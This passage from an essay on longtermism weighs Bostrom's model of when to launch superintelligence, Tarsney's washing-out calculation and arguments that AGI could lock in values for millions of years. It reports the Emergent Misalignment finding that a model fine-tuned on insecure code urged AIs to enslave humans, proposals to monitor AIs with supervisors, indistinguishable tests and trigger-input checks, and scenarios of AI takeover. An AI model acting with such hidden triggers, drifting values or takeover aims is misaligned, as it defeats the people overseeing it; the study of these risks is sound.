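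This is a good reason to distrust the alarm or excitement that surrounds a technology before anyone has used it. But it is about how a change feels, and an enormous change can feel ordinary. Cascio himself describes a future in which people have vastly extended lifespans and find them unremarkable. Their society could be posthuman by Bostrom's criteria, even if they didn't call it that. Someone who cares how many people there are and how well they live would care little whether those people found their lives remarkable.

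The argument is also weaker for AGI than for augmentation. People who use IVF to have a child are still around to get used to the technology. An AGI could do its work without any particular person using it, and it could replace people in the jobs that give them influence. If AIs ran companies and armies, people might well come to find this normal, but they would have less power to change it. The argument wouldn't apply if AIs took control and killed everyone, because it depends on people surviving to get used to the change.

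The speed of change also matters. People had decades to get used to IVF, while regulators and doctors dealt with its problems one at a time. Researchers who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to spread slowly enough for something similar to happen. If they are right, Cascio's argument also applies to much of what AI will do in the coming decades, though he gives no reason to expect that pace.

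### Whether the far future distracts from present harms

Several critics object less to the forecasts than to their political effects. The philosopher Alice Crary argues that longtermism draws attention away from the institutions that cause suffering now. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They say that AI companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid responsibility for systems that already harm marginalised people. The science journalist Adam Becker makes a similar case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). In a passage that Ćirković quotes, Becker says that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions", and that more technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them.

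Ćirković replies, in a very hostile review, that no future of any kind is possible unless people manage existential risks. He also accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligent AI impossible while demanding regulation to stop companies from building it. He argues that Becker defines technology too narrowly. Ćirković adopts the novelist Ursula Le Guin's definition, "the active human interface with the material world", and counts many social solutions as technology.

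The charge of contradiction is weak. A company can do a lot of harm while pursuing something impossible, for example by using up electricity and money or by selling unreliable systems as if they were intelligent. Ćirković's point about existential risk is stronger, since a disaster that killed everyone would harm the people Becker wants to protect, but its strength depends on how likely such disasters are. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists consider AI the largest existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk could make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

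Experiments can partly test whether the far future draws attention from the present. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more in any case. This is evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. It doesn't show how governments and donors divide limited budgets, where money spent on AI safety can't also buy bednets.

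### How long people now alive should wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that caring about present people rather than future ones can make someone less cautious about AI. He counts only the interests of people now alive and sets aside future generations, digital minds and several other complications. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since all of us will otherwise die, most within decades.

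His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence works out, medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If it goes wrong, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance that it goes wrong. Launching now, instead of never, increases life expectancy if

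(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Most of this comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If people launch after t years, they can expect to live for

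(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years on average. The first part is the time they live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with this threshold, calculated from his formula, in the last column.

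| Risk removed each year | Wait if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch once risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 1% |

The "removed" percentages are shares of the remaining risk. Slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours one, because the safety work is soon finished. Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily.

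Bostrom's refinements to the basic model sometimes change the best launch date a lot. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. In the basic model, it is best to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each later year, it is best to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately, and if extra years matter less to people the more they already have, it is best to wait about four years. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait in all four cases is between about 7 and 11 years. The refinements therefore matter much less if safety research makes decent progress.

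Another version assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI to study. Bostrom assumes they could then reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, and more slowly after that. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving AI development into secret military programmes, and says that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

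People who count future generations would get a very different answer from the same kind of model. For them, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. The loss from delay itself, which Bostrom called astronomical waste, is tiny by comparison. If that chance is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, they should launch when the AI risk reaches about 1%, rather than 19%. If it starts at 20%, they should wait 29 years rather than 8 months. At Bostrom's death rate, about half of the people now alive would die in that time.

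The two views don't always disagree. If other dangers had a 2.5% chance of destroying civilisation each year, people who cared about the far future would be in almost as much of a hurry. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) finds that a gamble with a risk of a few per cent could be rational even for humanity as a whole. It also warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Someone who would otherwise have waited might launch if a technique cut the danger from 60% to 15%.

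The best time to launch also differs among people alive today. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's formula a person with 10 years left should accept a launch at 48% risk, while a person with 70 years left should wait until the risk is 11%. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worse off generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. He accepts that concern for grandchildren favours delay, but thinks concern for parents and grandparents roughly balances it.

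In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He also thinks Bostrom leaves out most of what people want, including the survival of humanity. He expects that most people would reject a thousand-year life if it came with even a small chance of an AI apocalypse. He criticises Bostrom for publishing the half of the analysis that favours speed and leaving future generations for later work.

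In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit points out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka objects that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments in practice care far more about living citizens than about people in future millennia. Another participant cites a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

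These objections mostly concern Bostrom's ethics, but his model also has factual gaps. It treats death as the worst result, although an AI or its owners could make people's lives worse than death. It also assumes that we need superintelligence to live much longer. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) or anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He says that if we knew the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for fifty years, which would then lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would today.

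### Living into the posthuman future

If people conquer ageing within the next few decades, with or without superintelligence, many people alive today could live into the far future. Vinge remarks that long-term thinking comes naturally to someone who might still be alive in 500 years. At the death rate Bostrom uses for a world without ageing, about 70% of the people alive when ageing ended would still be alive 500 years later, and about half after 1,000 years. About 97% of the years they could expect to live would come after the first forty years. They might also change so much that it would be unclear whether they were still the same people. That uncertainty matters a great deal on a view that counts only what is good or bad for particular individuals.

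If the people who live through the coming decades were also the people who lived afterwards, then even on a person-affecting view, much of the importance of those decades would come from what followed. Anyone who might live to 2500 has a personal interest in who controls the AIs then, and in whether a government that takes power in 2040 can ever lose it. But that interest would not extend to most of the future that longtermists care about, because fewer than one in a thousand of these people would be left after 10,000 years, and almost certainly none after a million.

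## Whether anything settled in the coming decades could last

To improve the world a million years from now, someone would need to have an effect that outlasts every person and institution that exists today. According to the washing-out objection, nobody can do this, because even if an action changed the next few decades, later events would cancel the difference it made, until the far future was no better or worse for it.

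MacAskill replies to this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He notes that people who raise it often make an exception for extinction, which could last. They conclude that concern for the far future gives us reason to prevent extinction, but little reason to improve institutions or values.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* turns the objection into a calculation. He sees several reasons to take the objection seriously. Political and economic forecasts become less accurate over longer periods, and even experts sometimes do little better than chance. Small changes in a complex system can have large effects later, so predicting the distant results of an action might require impossibly exact knowledge of the present. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead.

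He thinks the obstacle is our ignorance, not a lack of power. A person who knew the odds of every outcome of every possible action could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it.

Tarsney considers actions that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Such an action has a large long-run effect only if the better state lasts and the worse one would also have lasted without the action. A campaign that ends a cruel practice achieves little in the long run if the practice soon returns, or if it would have died out fifty years later anyway.

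His example compares two ways of spending $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life saved, this gives people about 10,000 more years of healthy life. The other reduces existential risk, and Tarsney counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now. Their expected value is

p × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral adds up every moment t from about the year 3022 until the universe can no longer support life. The symbols have these meanings:

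- p is how much the money raises the probability that a civilisation exists 1,000 years from now.
- E is the value that civilisation produces on Earth each year.
- S is the value it produces each year around each star it has settled, and n(t) is the number of those stars at time t.
- r is the yearly rate of events that cancel the effect, so e^(−rt) is the probability that none has happened by time t.

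A later catastrophe would cancel the effect of the money by destroying the civilisation it had saved. The effect would also be lost if aliens arrived or another intelligent species evolved, because they would have taken humanity's place if it had gone extinct.

Tarsney mostly chooses figures unfavourable to longtermism. He supposes that if all of humanity spent the next 1,000 years working only on its survival, its chance of surviving that period would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 2 trillionths of that work, so p is 2 in 100 trillion. He assumes that people begin to settle other stars in 1,000 years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million inhabitants per star. He can't estimate r with any confidence, so he tries many values. The table gives some of his results as multiples of the good that the health programmes do.

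| Yearly chance that something cancels the effect | Time for which the effect has an even chance of lasting | Value if people settle space | Value if they stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 years | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 690,000 years | 47 million | 0.012 |
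| 1 in 100 million | 69 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, reducing existential risk does more good than the health programmes when r, the chance that its effect ends in any given year, is below about 0.0135%. At that rate, the effect has an even chance of lasting about 5,100 years. If people stay on Earth, r has to be below about 0.0000012%, which gives the effect an even chance of lasting 58 million years. With space settlement, dividing r by ten makes spending on risk reduction 10,000 times more valuable over much of the range, because the effect lasts ten times as long and civilisation has time to reach 1,000 times as many stars.

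These thresholds also depend on p. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that spending $1 billion on AI safety would reduce risk by 1 in 100,000. If civilisation then survives until 3022, this makes p about 500,000 times Tarsney's figure. With their estimate, reducing risk would do more good than the health programmes even if civilisation stayed on Earth, as long as r was below about 0.6% a year.

Tarsney thinks that people who are unsure about r should average over the possibilities instead of picking one value. The most favourable possibilities then largely determine the average, even if they are unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r will be as low as 1 in a million. Reducing existential risk is then at least 47 times as good as the health programmes. If he adds small chances of much faster travel and of vast numbers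 of digital minds around each star, the figure rises to 160 billion. He considers his probabilities conservative, but one reviewer thought the chances of such fast travel and so many minds might be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

The result therefore depends on very small probabilities. The $1 million has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of affecting whether civilisation survives the next thousand years. Tarsney says that most of its advantage could come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of 1 in a billion billion or less, though on more optimistic estimates the probability could be 1 in 100 million or more. He concludes that the objection is serious but not fatal to longtermism. People who refuse to act on tiny probabilities may still reject the conclusion.

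Because of the averaging, it is also not enough for a critic to show that most effects fade within a few centuries, since even a small chance of an extremely stable civilisation could outweigh everything else. But Tarsney expects r to be higher for reforms of institutions or values than for extinction, because later people can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail. Anyone who defends working on such reforms for the sake of the far future has to explain how they could last much longer than past reforms have.

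### How long institutions have lasted

People generally write national constitutions to last, but Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton find in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half survive more than 19 years. If constitutions failed at a constant rate, that would be about 3.6% a year. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a failure rate of about 7 in 10 million a year, some 53,000 times lower.

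*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a paper by the same three political scientists, gives a mean lifespan of 17 years for constitutions since 1789. That would imply a failure rate of 5.9% a year, about 85,000 times too high. A constant rate would make the mean longer than the median, so it can't produce both figures, and the calculation is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

Tarsney's threshold for a civilisation that settles space is much easier to meet, but it still requires a failure rate about 270 times lower than that of constitutions. With his other figures, an improvement as fragile as a constitution would do less than a millionth as much good as the health programmes.

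A constitution's contents often survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues, in a 2007 version of the paper, compared constitutions with the ones they replaced on 92 features and found a correlation of 0.53. They also note that the Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, without any change in its authoritarian pattern of government. The way a country is governed therefore probably changes more slowly than the 19-year figure suggests. Elkins and colleagues find that design features such as a flexible amendment procedure can add tens of years to a constitution's life, but a million-year institution would need to last tens of thousands of times longer.

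In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss why past governments fell or changed their aims. Outsiders conquered some of them, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Rulers died, and their successors wanted different things. New technologies favoured new values. For example, farming brought people together in large groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread. Other governments fell to revolts, often because soldiers or officials stopped supporting them.

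Karnofsky adds in *Weak point in "most important century"* that governments have had little ability to monitor their own societies, and that droughts and other natural events disrupt even well-run ones. Many governments also don't want to keep things as they are, because voters expect them to make life better.

To last a million years, an institution would have to remove almost all of these causes of failure. If death, conquest, new technology and revolt each accounted for a quarter of failures, removing three of them would make institutions last only four times as long. Ageing may account for much less than a quarter. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

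### Preserving values and acting on them

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to remove all the main causes of instability. They begin with how people could preserve their values. Writing keeps a person's words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a dilemma that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose values it was meant to preserve.

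Computers can keep this information intact by storing several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven about 4 times in 10 billion. An earthquake or a meteor could damage every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many places. Losing all of them would then take a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

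The institution also needs someone to act on these values. Human soldiers and officials have aims of their own, but AGI could do all the work the institution needed to survive. MacAskill gives the example of a country that wants to keep its constitution forever. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and build every police and military robot to obey that AGI. If people later suspected that the AGI had changed, they could restart the original and ask it. He compares this to consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, about the American constitution.

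All this assumes that researchers have solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a lasting institution would only need to solve a fairly easy version of it. Its AIs could be about as intelligent as humans, and their values would only have to be close to the founders' values. If the institution could stop everyone else from using more capable but less trustworthy AI, it could also use very slow and expensive safety checks. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that if nobody solves the problem, AIs with other goals will probably take control.

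### Whether learning would change the values

An AI whose data is stored perfectly could still change because of what it learns. An AI that runs a society has to keep learning about the world. People's values often shift when they learn new facts or hear new arguments, and an AI's values could too if they weren't separate from the rest of its thinking. Learning can also change the concepts that define a goal. An AI tasked with protecting democracy would have to decide what democracy meant once some of the population could copy themselves.

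Experiments on recent AI models show that training on one subject can change behaviour on others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AIs should enslave humans. This is evidence that values can shift unexpectedly, but the shift came from further training, and a careful institution would try to test for such effects. The original model also remained available for comparison, as many of the proposed safeguards require.

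*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several of these safeguards:

- The institution could often reset its AIs to a state that it had already tested.
- Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, tell them about the situation in different ways, and let them discuss what to do.
- AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more and stop them from doing anything catastrophic.
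- Whenever an AI learned something important, the others could retest it, including in simulated emergencies that it couldn't tell from real ones.
- AIs with slightly different experiences could make the same decision separately and take a majority vote.

Majority votes among copies of an AI protect only against changes that affect the copies independently. Suppose each of eleven copies has a 10% chance of having drifted. If they drift independently, the chance that most of them have drifted is about 3 in 10,000. But if there is a 10% chance that they will all come across an argument that persuades them, voting doesn't reduce that danger.

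Supervisors who had not heard the argument might notice that the others had changed. The institution could then ban the argument, or go further and stop all philosophical or even technological progress. But an AI might behave well except when it saw something that its supervisors couldn't produce in a test, such as the factors of an extremely large number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest watching an AI closely whenever such an input appears, and examining its internal computations for signs of bad intentions.

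"AGI and Lock-in" argues that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate almost all the drift it wanted to. The paper makes this claim less confidently than its claims about storing information and defending the institution, because not every source of drift can be ruled out. Complete stagnation would make values easier to preserve for millions of years, but the paper acknowledges that it could also prevent civilisation from leaving Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, which the paper estimates will happen in 1 to 2 billion years.

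An institution that prevented all change could never correct its founders' mistakes. Founders could instead protect a procedure, such as voting or moral reflection, and let everything else change. A democracy protected this way might last a million years while its laws changed completely. Its founders would then have settled how people made decisions, but not what they decided.

### Staying in power

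The argument also assumes an institution that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, such as a world government or a group of countries that controlled most of the world's power. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that such an institution could protect itself from almost anything on Earth. Its AIs would be immune to pandemics, and stored energy or nuclear power would keep them running if dust from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun.

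Human opponents would be a larger problem, but the institution could assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, computing hardware that could probably match a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the size of the world economy. If computing became 100 times cheaper, it would cost $7 trillion. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that much less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power, or leaving to found a civilisation in space beyond its control.

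Their main uncertainty about whether the institution could keep control on Earth is cyberattacks, because an attack on a very centralised world could cause damage everywhere at once. Aliens might also be stronger than the institution, but the models used in this analysis suggest that any first contact is probably billions of years away.

They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. They give at least a 20% probability that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, and think it more likely than not if aliens don't interfere. They are estimating whether such stability is possible, not how likely anyone is to create it, and they accept that almost nobody may want an institution that could never change its goals.

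One argument for expecting lock-in eventually is that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society that opposes lock-in can always change its mind later, while one that chooses it may never be able to undo that choice. Neither argument shows that lock-in will happen soon. If the chance is 0.1% a year, lock-in is 99% likely within 5,000 years but only about 4% likely within the next 40.

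### Other ways for values to last

MacAskill estimates that this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about the future's value. He bases this on several other mechanisms too, most of which don't require one institution to rule the world. For example, two countries could build AIs to enforce a treaty between them if each could check what goals the other's AIs had.

Rulers could also avoid death. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with the copies. No successor would then have different aims, and nobody in a position to overthrow him would want to. Biological immortality would protect a ruler less well, because people who didn't age could still die in accidents, whereas digital people could keep backups. But a ruler who lived for a million years might still change his aims.

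People who die might still preserve their values by designing their successors. Parents today can't choose their children's values, and MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on each generation being free to disagree with the last. He expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator who could design the whole population wouldn't need secret police, because everyone would sincerely support the regime. The same technology could preserve a democracy's prejudices if most people wanted the next generation to share them.

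People may also become able to change their own minds directly. A religious believer could choose to make their faith unshakable by any evidence, and social pressure might lead others to do the same with their political beliefs. Someone who also made themselves want to keep the belief would be unlikely to reverse the change.

MacAskill expects new technology to disrupt societies less as they approach what he calls technological maturity, the point at which people have made every major invention. Future leaders would also predict events better and make fewer mistakes. This would remove the main process that has overturned arrangements everyone thought were secure.

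Distant star systems might be so easy to defend that nobody could ever conquer them. An auction or a race to claim them could then permanently determine who owned most of the universe. But the defenders' advantage would have to survive every later invention, and attackers eventually overcame the similar advantage that castles and trenches once gave. Even secure owners could trade their stars away or change how they used them, so protection from conquest wouldn't guarantee permanent values.

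Values might also become fixed without anyone intending it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) describe a cycle in which AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write. They tested the idea using simulations and records of conversations with GPT models, and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions were released. This fits their hypothesis, but the records cover only a few years and give no direct evidence about whether beliefs could stay fixed for centuries.

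### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could last a million years even if it wasn't able to last that long when it started. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to stay in power for 10 years. In that time it finds a way to secure the next 20 years, then uses those to secure the following 40, and so on. He says such a government has reached "lock-in escape velocity".

This makes the task look much easier than the comparison with constitutions suggests. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long, 17 periods cover more than a million years. A government with a 96% chance of surviving each period would have an even chance of surviving all 17. At the start, it would need a failure rate of about 0.4% a year, roughly a ninth of the rate for constitutions. Some institutions have achieved a rate that low, and the American constitution has lasted more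 than two centuries.

This is difficult because the yearly failure rate must then halve with each new period. By the seventeenth period, which lasts about 655,000 years, the government has to keep the rate to about 6 in 100 million. Past governments have also tried to use their power to gain more power, and something eventually stopped them. Escape velocity is therefore plausible only if AGI and other new technologies can remove the usual causes of failure, one after another.

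If they can, the decisive moment could come before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity. He suggests that America's founders may turn out to have done so, if the United States develops superintelligence first and builds lasting institutions on the liberal values in its constitution. Even that wouldn't show that the founders could have predicted it. They knew nothing about AI, and someone looking in 1787 for the constitution most likely to shape the far future would have had little reason to choose theirs. Tarsney's objection is about this kind of ignorance, though people today have the advantage of knowing which technology might matter.

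MacAskill notes that a thirteenth-century crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France, and that the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The Church destroyed the Cathars' beliefs permanently, but it couldn't keep western Europe Catholic. This suggests that people may find it much easier to eliminate a set of values forever than to make their own last.

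### Whether competition would continue

Robin Hanson criticised Karnofsky's claims about lock-in on his blog, Overcoming Bias. According to Karnofsky's summary, Hanson emphasises competition between societies. A government with complete control over its own people could still lose a war or fall behind a rival, and better technology wouldn't obviously prevent that, because its rivals would have the technology too.

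Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to remove competition than any other source of instability, but he describes three ways competition might still end. The first country to develop AI that automates research might gain the equivalent of a several-century lead within months and take control of the world. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be too hard to attack. Each is possible, but he gives no probabilities, and an agreement to divide the galaxy would last only if the parties could enforce it.

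He calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century. He calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident. He thinks most of his argument would hold without lock-in, because this could still be humanity's last chance to influence what replaces it. But that conclusion is much weaker for people who care mainly about the far future, because billions of years of unpredictable change could follow the transition.

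Karnofsky also argues that this century could be decisive even without lock-in. He describes three kinds of future: one in which governments fix whatever features of society they like, one in which competition continues and has predictable results, and one that stays open and unpredictable. If events this century determine which of these we get, he thinks they would be extremely important, even if the result is the open future.

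This argument works only if the open future lasts. By Karnofsky's reasoning, a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to choose it, so later people could close off the future we left open. He suggests that people might protect an open future by preventing both lock-in and uncontrolled competition. But rules that prevented both for billions of years would have to be extremely stable, and whoever wrote them would need most of the methods a dictator would need to rule forever.

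Continued competition might produce a stable result that nobody chose. Karnofsky expects competition to favour the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings, and says that the criticism on Overcoming Bias predicts a world of beings who do almost nothing but work. Such a future could last as long as one designed by a dictator, but people in the coming decades could influence it only if the competition's starting conditions affected who won.

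## Whether different routes lead to the same posthuman future

Forces other than competition could also bring civilisation to the same end state whatever people do in the next few decades. *AGI and Lock-in* describes five possibilities, and what happens in those decades determines the end state only in the last. In the other four, people can still make some difference.

| If this is true | What people in the coming decades can affect |
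|---|---|
| Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years | How long people last, and how well they live until then |
| Darwinian pressure will push life towards maximal reproduction | How good life is before competition takes over |
| Moral reflection will lead to one goal | How soon civilisation reaches it |
| Choices will stay unpredictable forever | Possibly a great deal, but nobody can tell in which direction |
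| Civilisation can become stable in many different shapes | Which shape it takes |

If extinction is nearly certain, every route leads to the same end, but the years before extinction can still contain a lot of value. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives already assumes that humanity lasts only a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* describes permanent unpredictability as unlikely.

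Darwinian competition determines the outcome only if nobody stops it, and moral reflection does so only if people are free to reflect and willing to act on their conclusions. If people in the coming decades could end the competition or prevent the reflection, the outcome would depend on what they do.

We can estimate an act's value without being sure which possibility is true. In the report's first worked example, the act was worth 90 units if it changed the odds of a lasting outcome. Someone who gave the last possibility a 20% chance, and thought the act worthless otherwise, should still value the act at 18 units, which is 18 times the value of everything in the coming decades.

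### Competition between digital minds

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that the development of life on Earth from single cells to conscious, reasoning animals is poor evidence that evolution tends to produce things we value. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to ask whether evolution has this tendency would be living on one of the others. A trend that has been good so far could also turn bad.

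He describes two ways this could happen once people can upload their minds and copy them. In the first, uploads start buying skills instead of keeping their own, first arithmetic, then language, until they pay others to make even their personal decisions. These more efficient uploads gradually displace those who do everything themselves. The result could be a rich and very complex society in which nobody is conscious. In the second, uploads stay conscious, but those who spend time on friendship, music or games lose out to those who only work.

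Bostrom points out that a population of uploads might double within days, and incomes would then fall until most copies could barely afford to keep running. Humans don't live like this today, partly because few of them try to have as many descendants as possible. A man who did would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity. Children also take years to grow up, so economies have been able to grow faster than populations.

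Small differences would matter a great deal in such a population. If pure workers doubled every 10 days and uploads with hobbies doubled every 11, the ratio of workers to hobbyists would grow tenfold in a year and about a thousandfold in three. The population would soon reach the limits of its resources, but the copies would then compete for them.

Art and play might survive as a way of showing off. A peacock's extravagant tail is a sign of fitness because only fit peacocks can grow one, and human wit may serve a similar purpose. Bostrom doubts that this would protect what we value. Uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders today rely on bank statements more than expensive watches. Displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch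 ceremonies.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think that competition would or wouldn't lead there. If it would, he thinks only a singleton could prevent it. This is his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government or a stable alliance. A singleton could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that lead richer lives. A country that tried this alone would fall behind rivals that cared only about output. Trying to stop ruthless competitors from arising wouldn't work either, because some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure. The singleton would therefore have to exist by about the time minds could copy themselves freely, or soon afterwards.

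In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi sees more ways to avoid this outcome. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming is Assadi's precedent. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to take up farming, move away or die. Stone Age people had no way to reach a worldwide agreement to stop this.

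A world government, or countries that coordinated without one, could stop such a process today. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their own licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. The process could also stop if defence became so much easier than attack that societies could ignore their rivals.

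Assadi argues that if competition always wins when all three of these protections are absent, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as their absence. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a world government, a 50% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of a lasting advantage for defenders if there is neither. The chance of having none of the three is then 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, you would have to raise all three chances to nearly 80%.

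Competition might take longer to determine the outcome than Bostrom's upload scenario suggests. Assadi notes that technology now changes too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to take over before conditions change again. Selection may become much stronger once invention slows down. The delay would give people more time to coordinate, but competition could change what they want in the meantime. If it does, those who finally stop it will choose a different future from the one we would have chosen.

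### Competition for space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applies the idea of selection to settlers who colonize one star and then send ships to others farther away. If nobody can enforce property rights over empty star systems, only settlers whose strategy gives them the highest sustainable speed will stay near the front. An observer could then predict how settlers at the frontier would behave without knowing what the first settlers wanted.

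Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that how our descendants treat their surroundings in space depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era". Nobody who set out later could overtake ships travelling close to the speed of light, so any rules would have to be in place, or built in, before the first ships left. Hanson (2003) writes that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe.

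His model assumes that settlers travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on. *Space races* replies that long-range settlement needs few generations, so competition might produce different strategies. Selection would have 10,000 generations if settlers crossed the 100,000 light years of the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years, but only one if they sent every ship directly from the Solar System.

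Selection at the frontier also wouldn't determine what happened behind it. A civilisation that wanted happy inhabitants could expand as fast as one that wanted only to expand, and fill its stars with people after the frontier had passed. Stars last for billions of years, so the civilisation would lose little by waiting. The plan would fail if the race to expand used up most of the resources, or if the settlers' values changed on the way.

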